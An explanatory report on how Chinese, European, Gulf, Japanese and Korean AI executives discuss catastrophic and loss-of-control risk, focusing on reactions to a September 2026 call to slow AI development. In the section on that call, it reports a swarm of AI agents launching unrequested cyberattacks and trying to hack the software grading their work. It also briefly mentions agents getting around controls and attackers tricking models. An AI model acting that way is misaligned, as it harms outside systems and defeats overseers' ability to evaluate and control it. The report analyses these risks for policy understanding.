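# What AI company leaders in China, Europe, the Gulf, Japan and Korea say about catastrophic risk

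## Who are these companies, and what counts as a statement about catastrophic risk?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of a society, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. Existential risk is the narrower and more serious chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system. It could be brief and local, or it could be the start of an existential catastrophe.

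The heads of the leading American AI companies often discuss catastrophic risk, and in September 2026 several of them called for slower development. Their counterparts in China, Europe, the Gulf, Japan and Korea get less attention in English. They answer to different governments, sell to different customers, and in many cases talk about AI mostly in languages other than English, so comparing their remarks takes some care.

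A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as people at most mental work. Speakers define it differently, so two executives who predict AGI for the same year may be predicting different things. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Some Asian executives call it ASI, for artificial superintelligence.

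A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. The developer cannot then recall copies or stop users from training away the model's refusals, which is why open weights come up in arguments about misuse. Open weights also let a bank or a ministry run a model on its own machines without depending on a foreign supplier.

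### The companies

China has the largest group of these companies. Baidu (search), Alibaba (online shopping and cloud computing), Tencent (the WeChat messaging app and games) and Huawei (telecoms equipment and chips) were all large before the current AI boom, and AI is one of several businesses at each. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot are younger firms that work almost entirely on AI. CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise* (2026) introduced their founders, Liang Wenfeng, Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin, to readers abroad.

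Europe's main AI company is Mistral, in Paris. It raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation above €21 billion, with Samsung among the investors, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). Gulf AI companies get most of their money from the state. Japan's SoftBank matters more as one of OpenAI's largest investors than as a developer of models. Korea's Naver and Samsung develop models, but their other businesses are much larger.

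Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, publishes an index that shows how close these companies' models are to the best American ones. It combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. In the edition of 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. No model with published weights scored above 32, so any open model from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent or Huawei in the results scored 32 or less. The evidence for the Gulf, Japan and Korea is less precise. Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that Mistral's newest model ranked first on the previous edition among models from outside the US and China, so its rivals in those regions ranked lower.

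| Company | Leader | Main owner or backer | Open weights? | Index score, October 2026 (best US model: 58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu (China) | Robin Li, co-founder | Listed; Li controls most votes | Some models | Open models: 32 at most |
| Alibaba (China) | Eddie Wu, chief executive | Listed | Many models | Open models: 32 at most |
| Tencent (China) | Pony Ma, co-founder | Listed; the Dutch investor Prosus holds the largest stake | Some models | Open models: 32 at most |
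| Huawei (China) | Ren Zhengfei, founder; Eric Xu, a rotating chair | Its employees, through a union body | Some models | Open models: 32 at most |
| DeepSeek (China) | Liang Wenfeng, founder | High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund | Yes | 32 |
| Zhipu, also Z.ai (China) | Tang Jie, founder | Listed in Hong Kong | Yes | 32 |
| Moonshot (China) | Yang Zhilin, founder | Private investors, including Alibaba | Yes, sometimes after a delay | 46 |
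| Mistral (France) | Arthur Mensch, co-founder | Private investors, including ASML and Samsung | Most models | 25 |
| G42 (UAE) | Peng Xiao, chief executive | Abu Dhabi state and royal investors; Microsoft | Some models | Behind Mistral |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Tareq Amin, chief executive | The Saudi sovereign wealth fund | Some models | Behind Mistral |
| SoftBank (Japan) | Masayoshi Son, founder | Listed; Son holds the largest stake | Some models | Behind Mistral |
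| Naver (Korea) | Choi Soo-yeon, chief executive | Listed | Some models | Behind Mistral |
| Samsung (Korea) | Lee Jae-yong, chair | Listed; the Lee family | No | Behind Mistral |

The last column is less reliable than it looks. On 9 October 2026 the state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the gap between the top Chinese and American models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Less than three weeks later, Artificial Analysis moved 60 percent of its index to tests with private questions or hidden answers, and the leader's margin over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Mistral Large 4 dropped from 38 points to 25. Le Fil IA, in *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), counted twelve models with published or promised weights that lost 12 to 16 points each, while Claude Opus 5.5's score held steady.

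The 12-point gap depends on counting Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open model, though its weights were not yet out. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reported that Moonshot had promised them by 4 November. Among models whose weights anyone could download, the gap was 26 points. The open models probably fell partly because public test questions had leaked into training data, which private questions are meant to prevent. But the new edition also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so some of the fall may be real weakness that the older tests missed.

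Others measure the distance in time. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, under pressure from export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers). Executives can cite a credible estimate whether they want to present their company as close to the frontier or far from its dangers.

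### One Chinese word for safety and security

*Anquan* (安全) covers both safety, in the sense of no accidents, and security, in the sense of no attacks or threats to the state. A translator could correctly translate the invented but typical sentence *Women gaodu zhongshi rengong zhineng anquan* as either "We take AI safety very seriously" or "We take AI security very seriously". The first makes an English reader think of loss of control, while the second suggests hackers and stolen data.

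Context often shows whether the Chinese word *anquan* means safety or security, as in *shipin anquan* (food safety) and *wangluo anquan* (cybersecurity). The meaning is harder to determine when a speech to officials mentions *AI anquan* without elaboration, so a translation there needs to include the original word. Japanese and Korean speakers usually use separate words for safety and security.

### What a false statement would cost

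Executives talk about extinction for many reasons. They may believe the risk is real, want attention, or be speaking in front of a minister. We can't know their motives directly, but we can ask what they would lose if a statement were false.

Interviews and speeches commit a leader to the least. A founder can tell a conference that AI could end humanity, or call the idea science fiction, without promising to do anything. Speeches are still useful because leaders explain their reasons in them, and when someone repeats an unwelcome view to different audiences for years, that is some evidence that they believe it.

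Signing a public commitment is somewhat riskier for a company. The best-known example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that companies first signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. No one can fine a company that signs and then does nothing, but journalists and governments can embarrass it. Publishing a safety framework exposes a company to more criticism because a framework is more specific. It lists the dangers the company tests for and what the company will do if a model reaches a set level, so outsiders can check whether test results have been published. However, the company writes the framework itself and can usually change it.

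A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the risks to its business in its stock-market filings, and investors or regulators can take legal action over a misleading description. Lawyers add dangers to these documents freely, because no one can later accuse the company of hiding a danger it listed. A paragraph on uncontrollable AI in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that the founder worries about it. A flat assurance that the company's models could never cause such harm would mean more, since the company could have to defend it in court.

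Leaked and private remarks are hard to place on this scale. The speaker did not expect the public to hear them, so had less reason to perform for it. But speakers may also tailor their remarks to a private audience, as when a founder pitches to investors. Often there is no recording, only a translation of one participant's notes.

It also matters whom a person speaks for. A chief executive speaking on a company stage commits the company, while even a senior researcher posting on a personal account does not. In early September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning about AI's threat to humanity. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) placed this just before the industry's change of tone. Coxon's warning committed only himself. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that committed the company, because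 it contained a promise in the company's name.

### The September 2026 call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. This reversed his earlier position on slowing down. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalled that in January Amodei had already called AI an existential risk but thought slowing down basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on regardless.

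Two things had changed Amodei's mind. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he said had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, had carried out cyberattacks that no one had asked for and tried to hack the software grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. Euronews' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls on AI companies to slow down* (2026) noted that Anthropic had just disclosed the use of its own models for cyberattacks, propaganda and dangerous biological research.

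The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to doing this immediately, regardless of what other companies did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. ABC News described the stages of this third step: a ban on narrow and clearly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, then testing of models before release, and, hardest of all, a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Training would continue under the plan, and progress would still feel fast.

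China is the biggest difficulty for the American plan. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. But he also wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, before Chinese projects pulled ahead. If that lead is nine months at most, Ahmed's figure, it is too short to provide the extra year or two, and the rest of the time has to come from an agreement with Beijing. What Chinese executives say about the danger is therefore directly relevant to whether the plan can work.

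The American response was quick, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the AI developer xAI, posted "Dario is right" on X an hour after publication. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed there at half past twelve. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction that evening but said the details needed work. The three men gave up little by posting. Altman's promise to let in outside evaluators as well means more, because people can check it. So does his statement, in an interview released that day, that OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing to concentrate on safety.

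Others objected, and *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collects the main replies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that every company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and can act alone. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all of them, said that market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft took a middle position, welcoming a deliberate pace and embedded evaluators but not control by a handful of companies. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, the call was an attempt at regulatory capture or an election-season stunt. President Trump also objected. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps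 that Anthropic had taken towards them.

Zuckerberg and Huang were mostly disputing who should set the pace, and someone can agree with them and still think the danger is real. The same distinction applies abroad. Berkowitz wrote on 13 September that "no one in China is having the same kind of we'd-better-stop moment," but the essay was then a day old and hardly anyone in China had had time to reply. Within weeks, leaders in every region had faced questions about it, including Eric Xu of Huawei and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. Executives in different countries rarely respond to the same proposal at around the same time, and here we can compare their answers.

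## What have the heads of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei said about AI's dangers?

Five days after Amodei published his essay, a reporter in Shanghai asked Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairs, what the company thought of American calls to slow down. Xu answered directly and gave his reasons. Robin Li, Jack Ma, Eddie Wu, Joe Tsai and Pony Ma made the remarks reported here before the essay came out and in response to other questions, so their remarks are not evidence of what they think about slowing down.

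### Baidu

Baidu's Robin Li heard the case that AI endangers humanity as early as March 2015, when he chaired a conversation with Bill Gates and Elon Musk at the Boao Forum in Hainan, China. Musk compared superintelligence to nuclear energy, which is much easier to release than to contain, and said that AI safety deserved far more effort than making AI more capable. Gates recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on how such a system might escape human control.

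Li set out his principles for AI on 26 May 2018, in a Chinese-language speech at a big-data fair in Guiyang. He said the highest principle is that AI be *anquan kekong*, or "safe and controllable". Hackers who took over a driverless car, for example, could turn it into a weapon that kills people, which he said was absolutely unacceptable. He also said AI should give people more equal access to technology, help them learn and grow instead of surpassing or replacing them, and ultimately bring them more freedom.

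The danger Li named was therefore an attack by outsiders on a product, which is the security sense of *anquan*. His line about not surpassing people goes further, but he offered it as a view of AI's purpose and did not explain how AI might surpass people or how likely that was. His remedy was also general. In March 2019, as a member of China's national political advisory body, he proposed that government departments bring together researchers, companies and the public to work out the ethics of AI.

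At the VivaTech fair in Paris in May 2024, Li said in English that AGI, by which he meant AI as smart as a human, was more than ten years away. Others were predicting two or five years. He said he feared that the technology was improving too slowly. In October he told a Harvard Business Review conference that AI would take another 10 to 30 years to displace human jobs, and that governments, companies and ordinary people needed to prepare.

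A distant date for AGI is a reason to worry less about loss of control in the near term, but a much weaker reason to worry less about misuse, because a model could help someone make a weapon long before it matched people at most mental work. Li gave his estimate four months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so he may well have a different one in late 2026. His speech at the Baidu World conference in November 2025 was about building AI into a company's everyday work to raise productivity. Few executives would bring up catastrophe at a product event, so the speech is weak evidence of whether he worries about it.

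### Alibaba

Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, used to sound more alarmed than Li. In June 2017 he told CNBC that the first technological revolution had led to World War I, that the second had led to World War II, and that this was the third. At Davos in January 2018 he called AI and big data a threat to human beings. Both times he was worried about social upheaval, above all job losses, and he called for better education and responsible companies.

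Jack Ma and Elon Musk debated loss of control in English at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 29 August 2019. "I don't think artificial intelligence is a threat," Ma said. He thought that people could never make anything smarter than themselves, and that machines could therefore never control them. Musk said he very much disagreed, and called one of Ma's assurances "famous last words". He thought the gap between future machines and people would be wider than the gap between people and chimpanzees.

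Ma knew that computers already beat people at chess and Go, but he said that computers are clever, which takes only knowledge and speed, while people are smart, which takes experience. Someone can accept that distinction and still agree with Musk. A chess program needs no experience of life to beat its programmer, and a system that was merely clever at hacking, persuasion and planning might outmanoeuvre people in the same way. Ma didn't rule this out, because he never showed that keeping control depends on the kind of smartness that machines lack.

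He was also twelve days from retiring as Alibaba's chairman, and he appeared in public much less after a speech on finance in October 2020 angered regulators. His successors pursued something he had called impossible. In February 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive, told investors that AGI was Alibaba's first goal. On 24 September 2025, speaking in Chinese at the company's Apsara conference in Hangzhou, Wu named a further goal, ASI, a system that improves itself and surpasses people. He said AGI was now a certainty and only a starting point for ASI.

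Wu described three stages of AI development. In the first, AI learns from human writing until it can reason in general. In the second, it acts in the world by using tools and helping people with their work. In the third, it gets raw data directly from the physical world and learns for itself, which could include building its own training systems and upgrading its architecture. Past a certain point, he said, technological progress would accelerate beyond what people can imagine. To prepare, Alibaba would add to the 380 billion yuan it had already promised for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and by 2032 its cloud data centres would use ten times as much energy as in 2022.

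A year later, Amodei gave self-improving AI as a main reason to slow down. Wu asked how people would get along with an AI more capable than they are. He answered that Alibaba was very optimistic, and that people would work with AI in new ways and it would multiply what each of them could do, much as electricity had multiplied physical strength. He did not discuss what might happen if the self-improvement went wrong, or propose any safeguard against it. Since he called AGI certain and the road to ASI increasingly clear, he could hardly have replied, as Li might, that the problem was too far off to discuss.

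Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chair, has talked more about the AI race than about its consequences. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, a podcast host and the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that China was about two years behind the leading American developers. At an HSBC conference in Hong Kong in March 2025, he warned of the beginnings of a bubble in data-centre construction, which is a danger to investors. At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles in September 2025, he criticised Americans for defining victory as having the strongest model, and said that what counts is how quickly people put AI to use. All three remarks were in English. Tsai did not say so, but if he is right about what counts, China would lose less from a slowdown at the frontier, because a country can spread existing models through its economy while it trains new ones more slowly.

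### Tencent

Pony Ma, who is not related to Jack Ma, gave Tencent's formula at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2018. AI should be knowable, controllable, available and reliable. In Chinese each of the four words begins with *ke*, "able to be", which makes the list easy to remember, and Tencent's research institute later turned it into an English acronym, ARCC, which it pronounced "ark". ("Knowable" became "comprehensible".)

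Pony Ma's list names qualities of a good system, which an AI product can lack in small ways or large ones. It covers both a bank's credit model that nobody can explain, which is not knowable, and a swarm of agents that nobody can shut down, which is not controllable. The list does not rank these problems, so it does not show whether he took loss of control seriously. The word "controllable" does not settle the matter either, because it has a wide range of meanings in Chinese politics. DigiChina's *Forum* describes an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal in which human control seems to include preserving human judgment and power, whereas Western debates about AI safety emphasise superintelligence.

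In March 2019, as a delegate to the national legislature, Pony Ma proposed that China strengthen the ethics of science and technology, under the slogan *keji xiangshan*, "tech for good". Tencent made the slogan part of its mission statement that November.

Pony Ma's best-known later remarks on AI are about opportunity. According to Chinese press reports, he told shareholders at Tencent's annual meeting in May 2023 that he had first thought of AI as a once-in-a-decade opportunity, but now thought it was one that comes once in several hundred years, like electricity. He said Tencent was in no hurry to show half-finished work, because bringing out the light bulb a month earlier matters little in an industrial revolution. His reasons for waiting were commercial rather than about safety. He wanted to get the algorithms, computing power and data right first.

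### Huawei before September 2026

Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, discussed the dangers of AI with the historian Yuval Noah Harari at Davos on 21 January 2020, speaking in Chinese through an interpreter. Harari argued that biological knowledge multiplied by computing power multiplied by data equals the ability to hack humans, meaning to understand people better than they understand themselves and to manipulate them. He feared that a few governments or companies with that ability could control everyone else, and that poorer countries could become data colonies.

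Ren thought this was too pessimistic. He said that people had lived with fear of the atomic bomb and that AI would not do as much harm. He also said Huawei worked only on weak AI, meaning systems that do a bounded task with clear rules and data, such as running a mine. The comparison with the bomb offers little reassurance, since a technology can be less destructive than nuclear weapons and still cause a catastrophe. His point about weak AI described Huawei's products in 2020, but by 2026 the company was building computers for other companies to train general-purpose models on.

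In later remarks, Ren described AI as more important but no more dangerous. At a meeting with programming-contest students, published in translation in Geopolitechs' *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei*, he compared AI with Britain's invention of trains, textile machinery and steamships. The threat he discussed was to Huawei, which American sanctions had left with less computing power than its competitors. He said the company still could not claim to have secured its survival.

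In June 2025 Ren told the *People's Daily*, in Chinese, that AI may be the last technological revolution in human society. 21世纪经济报道's *华为高层内部万字长文曝光* (2026) repeated the remark and reported his view that AI would take decades or centuries to develop and that China had many advantages. Meng Wanzhou, one of Huawei's rotating chairs, repeated the idea in the company's 2025 annual report and added that the revolution was "destined to be turbulent yet transformative", as quoted in English in DIGITIMES's *Huawei 2025 annual report reveals why its AI strategy starts with infrastructure*.

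Ren may simply have meant that AI is very important. His remark may remind English-speaking readers of the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. But Ren attached no such condition, and he described a revolution that lasts for centuries, which does not sound like Good's sudden explosion of intelligence.

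Ren was more specific on 14 November 2025, when he met coaches and winners from the International Collegiate Programming Contest at Huawei's research campus outside Shanghai. Huawei published the minutes in English as *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025). According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei boss Ren Zhengfei’s Latest Remarks on AGI, Quantum, Talent, Compute*, Ren thinks the United States pursues AGI and superintelligence out of an interest in what a human is and where society is going, while China wants AI for practical tasks, such as dangerous work in mines and cement works. On that view, the risks of superintelligence are mainly a problem for whoever is trying to build it. Seven weeks earlier, Wu had announced that Alibaba was trying to do so.

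### What Eric Xu said on 17 September 2026

Xu had talked about AI ethics for years. MIT Technology Review's *China’s Huawei has big ambitions to weaken the US’s grip*, written before the spring of 2019, treated his statements as partly an attempt to lead the world's AI development. In 2026 he answered a more pointed question at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference in Shanghai. He and Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, had come to explain a design for making a million processors work as one computer, and both were taking questions.

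Xu said people in China feel AI's risks less because of differences in the level and pace of development between China and the United States. Chinese models are mostly open, he said, so anyone can see how far they have come. American developers have more computing power, and perhaps only they know how far their models have come. He said Chinese developers need to speed up, and may come to agree with the Americans when they can feel the risks too. He ended by saying that AI needs both development and risk control, and must serve good, not evil.

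The published versions of his remarks differ in how strongly he put this. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) quoted him in English the same day. Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026) carried Huawei's own English summary, issued on 30 September. Neither English version names a translator. According to IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), Huawei posted the exchange on its own channels on 5 October, and the passages quoted there closely match Huawei's English summary. 母's *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (2026), a Chinese summary from 7 October, is worded differently. The last row of the table translates it literally.

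| Version | On feeling the risks | On speeding up |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, 17 September | The risks Americans perceive are "something that people in China or AI model providers in China cannot" | Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to a level where they could also feel the risks |
| Media OutReach Newswire, 30 September | "The market feeling about AI risks might be weaker in China" | Chinese developers "need to speed up their pace" until they too could feel the risks |
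| 母, 7 October | The risks Americans feel "may not be felt strongly in China" | "China still has to speed up its own pace for now"; once it can truly feel the risks, it may feel as the Americans do |

In the Reuters version, Chinese developers are unable to perceive the risks. In the other two they only feel them less, which might be true of people who had all the facts and had judged them less worrying. The difference in the last column matters more. Both English versions can be read as telling Chinese developers to speed up in order to feel the danger, which would be strange advice. In the Chinese summary, speeding up comes first, and developers will come to feel the danger along the way. That makes more sense and may be closer to what Xu meant, but the Reuters quotation is the oldest of the three, and the Chinese text could equally be a later, tidied-up version.

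Every version of Xu's answer uses the word "risk", *fengxian* in Chinese, so the ambiguity of *anquan* does not arise. Xu never said which risk he meant. Loss of control is the natural reading, because the question was about the American call and Amodei had written about swarms of agents out of control. Xu gave no probability and named no red line, test or capability level at which a Chinese developer should stop.

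### Does Xu's conclusion follow?

His argument can be set out in steps. The third is unspoken, but the argument needs it.

1. American developers have more computing power, and only they know how advanced their models are.
2. Chinese models are mostly open, and anyone can see that they are less advanced.
3. A developer feels the risks of AI only when its own models reach a certain level.
4. Chinese developers therefore feel the risks less than American ones do.
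5. Chinese developers should therefore speed up, and at that level they may agree with the Americans.

The claim about computing power is sound. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, described how China is building around limits on its computing power, and Xu said that Huawei could not make enough chips for the Chinese market. It is harder to say how far behind the Chinese models are. Two days before Xu spoke, Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, quoted the China scholar Samm Sacks, who called the gap "narrow and fragile". Later evidence favours Xu. Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, and the new version showed a wider gap than the old one. In November, Ahmed estimated that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

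But a nine-month lag is short. If it stayed constant, Chinese developers would reach the American level of September 2026 by June 2027. If people start to feel the risks at that level, Chinese developers have less than a year to prepare for them. At the same event, Liao also forecast that within two years China would have six or seven frontier laboratories, all training models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters, compared with about 5 trillion for the large models at the time.

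Xu's remark about openness is only half right, because published weights show what a finished model can do but not what a company is running internally, what data it trained on, or what its safety tests found. Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, had made part of this point in a talk to new employees that the company released two days earlier. According to 21世纪经济报道, he complained that most leading open models are released only as weights, which makes it difficult for companies to train them further. The openness may not last either. DigiChina noted media reports of possible restrictions on access to Chinese open models.

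The unspoken third step has some independent support. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) pairs Xu's answer with a comment by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI moves faster in the United States and is closer to the frontier there, so people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things. Anthropic made a related argument for itself in 2023. It wrote that some of the most serious safety problems might appear only in AI near the human level, and that researchers could make little progress on them without access to such systems. Anyone who accepted that as a reason for Anthropic to build frontier models should also take it seriously from Huawei.

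Still, a developer can know about a danger without having produced it. In the incident Amodei described, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which didn't need a frontier model of its own to be affected. In the week Xu spoke, OpenAI also said it would regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and Chinese engineers can read those disclosures. Chinese officials evidently recognised the danger already. Reuters reported that the government was drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents, with safeguards covering agents that get around controls or attack outside systems. Even a developer with highly capable models may miss the danger if it never tests its agents for deception.

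If Xu is right up to the fourth step, that explains why people in Shanghai worry less than people in San Francisco, but it doesn't give anyone in Shanghai a reason to go faster. To justify going faster, Xu would also need to claim either that Chinese developers would recognise the dangerous level in time to stop there, or that staying behind is worse than reaching that level.

Xu cannot easily rely on the first. If only the Americans know how advanced their models are, he doesn't know where the dangerous level is or how soon Chinese models will reach it. Open weights make a late discovery worse, because a developer that notices the risk only after publishing its model cannot recall the copies. If Amodei is right, the warning might come only six to twelve months before the disaster.

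The best argument for Xu's position is that staying behind is worse. A developer that trails the leaders adds little danger by reaching a level they have already passed, and removes little by holding back, since the Americans will get there first either way. A slowdown proposed by the leaders also protects their lead. Amodei tied the length of the slowdown to that lead, so from a Chinese point of view he was asking for a pause that would end as soon as China drew level. A Chinese executive might reasonably conclude that China will get a better agreement once it has caught up, and that its researchers will then also have systems worth studying.

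The best reply on the American side is that every month Chinese developers gain on that lead leaves a month less for safety work in both countries. If everyone took Xu's advice, dangerous systems would arrive sooner and the time for dealing with them would be used up. Chinese commentators had made a similar point before he spoke. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a *Global Times* article from 14 September, experts argued that the winner of the race would not escape its risks and that cooperation was the only way forward. They were criticising Washington, but a shared risk is a reason for caution in Beijing too. Analysts who spoke to CBS News for *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) feared that the two countries could race humanity "off a cliff".

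The American reply seems stronger to the extent that an agreement is possible. If Beijing and Washington could verify each other's restraint, China would gain little by catching up first, and both countries would lose time waiting. If they can't, an American whose country was behind might well give the same advice as Xu.

Xu supposed that the Americans might be seeing something real, and that Chinese developers might one day see it too. He didn't call the American fears foolish or insincere. He conceded more than some critics in the United States. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, for example, said at the All-In Summit that nobody in China talks about AI doom, IT之家 reported.

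Huawei has a financial stake in how fast AI advances. It is China's main domestic supplier of the hardware for training advanced models, and Reuters put the Chinese market for AI chips at $50 billion. According to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), the keynote on the morning of Xu's answer presented computing power as the core of Huawei's AI strategy and hardware as the way to earn from it, with new Ascend chips due every year to 2029. Guo had told the new employees that Huawei's goal in computing was to become Nvidia, in a talk that Yicai Global's *Huawei Sees AI as Major Growth Opportunity, Supervisory Board Chief Says* (2026) reported in English. Like Huang, Xu sells AI hardware and doesn't want customers to buy less of it.

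A slowdown might have cost Huawei very little in the short run, because it was selling everything it could make. In the fuller exchange that 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026) published in Chinese, Xu expected the world's supply of AI hardware to catch up with demand around 2029, and later in mainland China. But Huawei's investment in factories and future chips pays off only if demand keeps growing into the 2030s.

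A reporter also asked Xu what cooperation he hoped for from the following week's meeting between the Chinese and American leaders, where AI was on the agenda. He replied that Chinese companies wanted to coexist peacefully in a competitive market without government interference. 信報's *AI危機丨華為:中國發展水平不足以遭遇類似美國前沿風險* reported the same hope, that both governments would leave the market alone. Amodei's third step requires those governments to intervene by agreeing on how fast companies may develop AI.

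## How did DeepSeek move from near silence to a written policy on loss of control?

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek named loss of control in a company policy as one of four dangers it would test for, and set conditions under which it would not release a model's weights. Until then the company had published little about such dangers, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had rarely spoken in public. Eleven weeks earlier, Eric Xu had said that Chinese developers might come to feel AI's risks once they had caught up, which DeepSeek had not yet done when it wrote the policy.

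### Liang's interviews and DeepSeek's early papers

Liang gave two long interviews in Chinese to the business publication Waves (暗涌), in May 2023 and July 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk translated them into English. In the first, Liang, a hedge-fund manager, said he was training language models to find out whether human intelligence is mostly a matter of language. He also hoped that even a small app could use a large model cheaply, so that a few companies would not have a monopoly. In the second, he said AGI might take two, five or ten years but would arrive within our lifetimes. He also said DeepSeek would keep its models open and that its main problem was the American ban on exports of advanced chips, not money.

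Liang did not discuss loss of control, AI-assisted weapons or extinction in either interview. The danger he raised was monopoly. The questions were mostly about business and research, so the omission is weak evidence of what he thinks. But a belief that AGI was far off can't explain it, because Liang thought AGI might be two years away. Robin Li, who thought AGI was more than ten years away, could treat its dangers as distant for that reason.

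DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with its R1 reasoning model. It first wrote about AI's dangers in detail that September, in a *Nature* paper on R1 with Liang as corresponding author. Liang and colleagues wrote that attackers could trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, that better reasoning made such plans more workable, and that anyone could train the protections out of a public model. They rated R1's safety as moderate on its own and higher when DeepSeek's servers filtered its inputs and outputs. All of these dangers involve a person misusing a model that is still under human control.

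By then, DeepSeek had signed a set of Chinese industry safety commitments (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It also mentioned reducing the risks of improper use in a guide to how its models work. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relayed a report from unnamed sources that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its models for frontier risks. The company published neither the results nor the scope of the evaluation. When it released its V3.2 model in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* complained that there was no sign of any safety testing beforehand. DeepSeek may have tested V3.2 privately too, but outsiders could not learn anything from an undisclosed test.

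### Chen Deli's warning about work

DeepSeek made its first appearance at a major public event since R1 on 7 November 2025, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Liang left the speaking to Chen Deli, a senior researcher. In Reuters' English translation of his Chinese remarks, Chen said he was extremely positive about the technology, but "I view the impact it could have on society negatively."

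Chen said AI would help people in the short term, could be good enough to take over some of their jobs within five to ten years, and could do the rest of their work within ten to twenty. Society could then face a massive challenge, Chen said, and technology companies would need to act as its "defender".

Counting from 2025, the worst of this would come between 2035 and 2045. Chen was warning about work and social order, not about deaths or loss of control of an AI system. The harm could come from machines doing exactly what their owners ask. Such strain could in principle make a society collapse, which would be a catastrophe, but Chen did not go that far.

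Chen's pessimism carries some weight because he was talking about the likely effects of his own employer's product and had nothing obvious to gain. His idea of technology companies as protectors is less convincing, because they would earn money from each job their models took over, and he did not explain what they would do for the people who lost those jobs.

### The leak of July 2026

In May 2026 Liang talked to potential investors behind closed doors for nearly four hours. A transcript leaked in July and spread quickly on Chinese social media. Feng (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post* that DeepSeek did not confirm it was authentic. Liang returned repeatedly to the idea of "restraint", but he meant restraint in business, such as low profit margins, affordable prices and open models, rather than holding back a dangerous model.

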